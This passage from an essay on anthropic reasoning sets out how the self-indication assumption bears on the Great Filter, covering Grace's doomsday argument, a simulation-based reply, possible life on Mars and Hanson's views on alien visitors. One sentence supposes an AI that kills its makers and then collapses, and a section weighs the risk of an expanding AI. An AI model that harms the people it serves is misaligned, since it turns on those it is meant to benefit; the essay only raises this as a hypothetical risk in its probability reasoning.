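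Self-sampling can support almost the same conclusion for a different reason. If the future population will be enormous, we would be unlikely to find ourselves among the few who came before it. The ordinary doomsday argument is that our position in the order of births therefore makes a short future for humanity more likely. Hanson recalls in *Beware Future Filters* that he had adopted SIA because it blocks this argument. Grace discovered that SIA leads to a doomsday argument of its own, a result Hanson called important but depressing.

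*SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* explains why the two effects don't cancel. When we are unsure only how many people will live later, self-sampling favours a small total and SIA favours a large one, so they cancel exactly. When we are unsure how many people are alive now, both favour a larger number. The Great Filter involves both kinds of uncertainty. In the example above, combining the two rules means multiplying the share of observers at our stage by the total number of observers. The result is 1 for the early filter and 1,000 for the late one, whatever the size of the later population.

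Grace's undergraduate thesis, *Anthropic Reasoning in the Great Filter*, also considered a third principle, which the Lifeboat Foundation's profile *Katja Grace* identifies as full non-indexical conditioning. Under it, we update on the existence of somebody with exactly our memories and experiences. If each planet at our stage has the same tiny chance of producing such a person, 1,000 planets are almost 1,000 times as likely to produce one as a single planet is, so the principle gives the same answer as SIA. If the universe is so large that such a person is certain to exist either way, we don't update.

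The thesis finds that all three principles raise the expected risk of human extinction, although self-sampling gives different results for some parameters. Its abstract, quoted in Synthetic Zero's *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric*, concludes that we should expect more risk if we are confident that one of the three is right. That condition matters because someone who applies self-sampling and counts only observers at our stage can see no reason to place the filter earlier or later.

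Few people have found a mistake in the derivation. *[Resolved] Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* presented an objection, which its author withdrew after deciding that it framed the problem badly. The stronger objections are to SIA, which can outweigh almost any evidence against a theory if that theory has enough observers. Philosophers call this the problem of the presumptuous philosopher, who settles a question in physics just by counting the observers in each theory.

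*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the idea to life spreading between stars. A universe where this happens might have a billion times as many civilisations as one where it doesn't. Even if we initially gave it a one in a million chance, SIA would make it 1,000 times as likely as the alternative. The paper accepts this result and concludes that our galaxy should contain many living planets, which makes the silence harder to explain. It seems at least as reasonable to distrust SIA because it produces this result without any biological evidence.

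Part of the disagreement may be about what the probabilities are for. A commenter on *Future Filters* suggests asking instead what we should do in a particular decision. Suppose every civilisation at our stage bets one unit, at even odds, that the filter is late. In the late-filter world 1,000 civilisations win, and in the early-filter world one loses, so betting on a late filter does very well if we add up everyone's winnings. If we care only about how many worlds contain a correct bet, neither choice is better. The example clarifies the dispute but doesn't settle it, because we would still have to decide which total matters when we plan for our own future.

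Even if SIA is right, it favours there being many civilisations at our stage without favouring any particular explanation of what stops them. Suppose we start with a 98% chance that we are the only civilisation at our stage, a 1% chance that there are 1,000 and a disaster destroys nearly all of them, and a 1% chance that there are 1,000 and they survive but can never travel between stars. Under SIA, the chance that we are alone falls to about 5%, and the other two rise to about 48% each. Grace's argument makes a future filter likely in this example, but the chance that the filter is a catastrophe is only about 50%.

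### What SIA implies about AI

Grace's conclusion that AI is not a big threat depends on SIA, because the silence alone is weak evidence against an expanding AI. The earlier example with four cases started with a 50% probability that a civilisation has a one in ten chance of producing such an AI, and the silence lowered that probability to 42%.

Under SIA, the fall is much larger. The cases with 1,000 other civilisations contain 1,001 civilisations like ours, so we multiply their probability by 1,001. The case with many civilisations and rare expanding AIs then becomes almost certain, and the probability that the chance is one in ten falls to about 0.3%. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore worry much less about an AI that spreads visibly and much more about whatever else has stopped so many civilisations.

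The self-indication assumption (SIA) makes every silent catastrophe more worrying, including pandemics and an AI that kills its makers and then breaks down or never spreads into space.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses Bostrom's simulation argument to reply that SIA also favours the opposite of Grace's conclusion. A civilisation with enormous computing power could simulate people at our stage in enough detail to give them experiences like ours. If many civilisations do this, most people with our experiences are simulated. SIA counts simulated people too, so it favours worlds where many civilisations survive long enough to run simulations.

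Extending the two-world example shows how large the effect is. Suppose each surviving civilisation simulates a million civilisations at our stage, all with an empty sky. A third world, in which all 1,000 civilisations survive, then becomes possible, because its simulated inhabitants would see no sign of the real civilisations outside.

| World | Civilisations that survive | Weight under SIA without simulations | Weight under SIA with simulations |
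|---|---|---|---|
| Early filter | 1 of 1 | 1 | About 1 million |
| Late filter | 1 of 1,000 | 1,000 | About 1 million |
| No filter | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0, since we would see them | 1 billion |

If all the scenarios start out equally likely, the world with no filter ends up with more than 99% of the probability. Even with only ten simulations per survivor, it would get about 91%. The early and late filters become almost equally likely, because nearly everyone like us is simulated in both.

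The reply also assumes that simulated people would be conscious, and that surviving civilisations would want to create them and give them an empty sky. Someone who rejects any of these assumptions can keep Grace's conclusion. But someone who trusts SIA enough to accept odds of 1,000 to 1 from a count of observers can't easily ignore a possibility that might add a million observers for each survivor. If we are simulated, the result shows that other civilisations survived. It doesn't show that we will, because our future would depend on whoever runs the simulation.

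### Why life on Mars would be bad news

In his 2008 essay, Bostrom hoped that the search for life on Mars would find nothing. If life had begun independently on two planets around the same star, it would presumably have begun on a great many others, so the origin of life could not be much of a filter. More of the filter would then have to come later, and some of it might lie ahead of us. Fossils of complex life would be worse news than fossils of microbes, because they would show that more of the past steps were easy.

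Suppose the filter is 20 powers of ten, of which the origin of life accounts for 10, later past steps for 8, and our future for 2. We then have a 1 in 100 chance of spreading through space. If the origin of life turned out to be easy, the other steps would have to account for all 20. Dividing them in the same proportion puts 16 behind us and 4 ahead, and our chance falls to 1 in 10,000. If we decided instead that complex cells were even harder to evolve than we thought, our chance would hardly change. How far it falls depends on how hard the remaining past steps could plausibly have been.

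The life would also have to have begun independently of ours. Impacts have thrown rocks from Mars to Earth, and microbes might have travelled inside them. Hanson noted in 1998 that if life spread from one planet to the other, we would learn little from finding it. He thought a large past filter could even become easier to believe if life had begun before the solar system and reached both planets from elsewhere, because evolution would have had perhaps ten billion more years for its hardest steps.

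In September 2025, the team behind NASA's Perseverance rover reported a possible biosignature (a feature that life might have made) in a mudstone from Jezero crater, where a river once flowed into a lake. The rock contains organic carbon and small dark-rimmed spots with iron phosphate and iron sulphide. On Earth, microbes often produce such minerals when they feed on organic matter. Chemical reactions without life can also produce them, and the rover's instruments can't rule that out. As of October 2026, the finding is unconfirmed, and the sample that laboratories would need to test it properly is still on Mars.

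An unconfirmed sign should change our estimates only moderately. Suppose we think life is equally likely to begin easily or almost never, and that if it begins easily, Mars had a 50% chance of its own life. Suppose we also had a 40% chance of finding such a rock if Mars once had life, and a 10% chance if it didn't. Finding the rock then raises the probability that life begins easily from 50% to 71%. If there is also a 30% chance that rocks carried life between the planets, the probability rises only to 61%. These numbers are invented, but they show why this discovery is mildly bad news at most. A sample that clearly came from living things with a chemistry clearly unlike ours would be much worse news.

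Even that would hardly change the view of someone who accepts SIA. They already believe that civilisations at our stage are common, so they expect life to begin easily.

Hanson extended Bostrom's reasoning to advanced aliens in *Seeing ANYTHING other than huge-civ is bad news* (2021). He was responding to a Vox article, which suggested that alien probes among the UFOs would be a hopeful sign because at least one civilisation would have survived well beyond our stage. Hanson replied that the size of the whole filter depends on the absence of huge, visible civilisations, which the probes wouldn't change. They would only show that the filter up to the visitors' stage is smaller than we thought, so the rest of it must be larger. He added that any such visitors would probably be here to stop us from expanding. The only good news he could imagine was a huge civilisation that astronomers had somehow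 overlooked, or detailed evidence that we are close to expanding irreversibly ourselves.

His conclusion is right about our chance of becoming visible across space, but not necessarily about our chance of survival. Meeting a peaceful civilisation a million years older than ours would show that a civilisation can last that long. The remaining filter would then seem more likely to be a limit on expansion and less likely to be a catastrophe. Ruins would be worse news for our survival than living neighbours, though both would show that civilisations can reach our stage without spreading far through space.

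Hanson's title does not mean that every observation is bad news. If finding microbes on Mars would lower our chances, a thorough search that finds none must raise our chances a little. But finding a huge civilisation in a distant galaxy would be good news, so another empty survey of distant galaxies makes the total filter look slightly larger and our prospects slightly worse.

We may eventually learn more from telescopes than from Mars, because telescopes can examine many planets that have never exchanged rocks with ours. Mills and colleagues describe what to look for in the atmospheres of Earth-like planets. If the origin of life is the hard step, hardly any will show signs of life. If life begins easily but photosynthesis or an oxygen-rich atmosphere is hard to get, many will resemble the early Earth and very few the present one. If there are no hard steps, planets should be at all these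 stages, depending on their age, and signs of technology should be common on the older ones. The most troubling result would be many planets with oxygen but no signs of technology, because either the last steps to intelligence would have to be very hard or civilisations would have to disappear soon after they appear.
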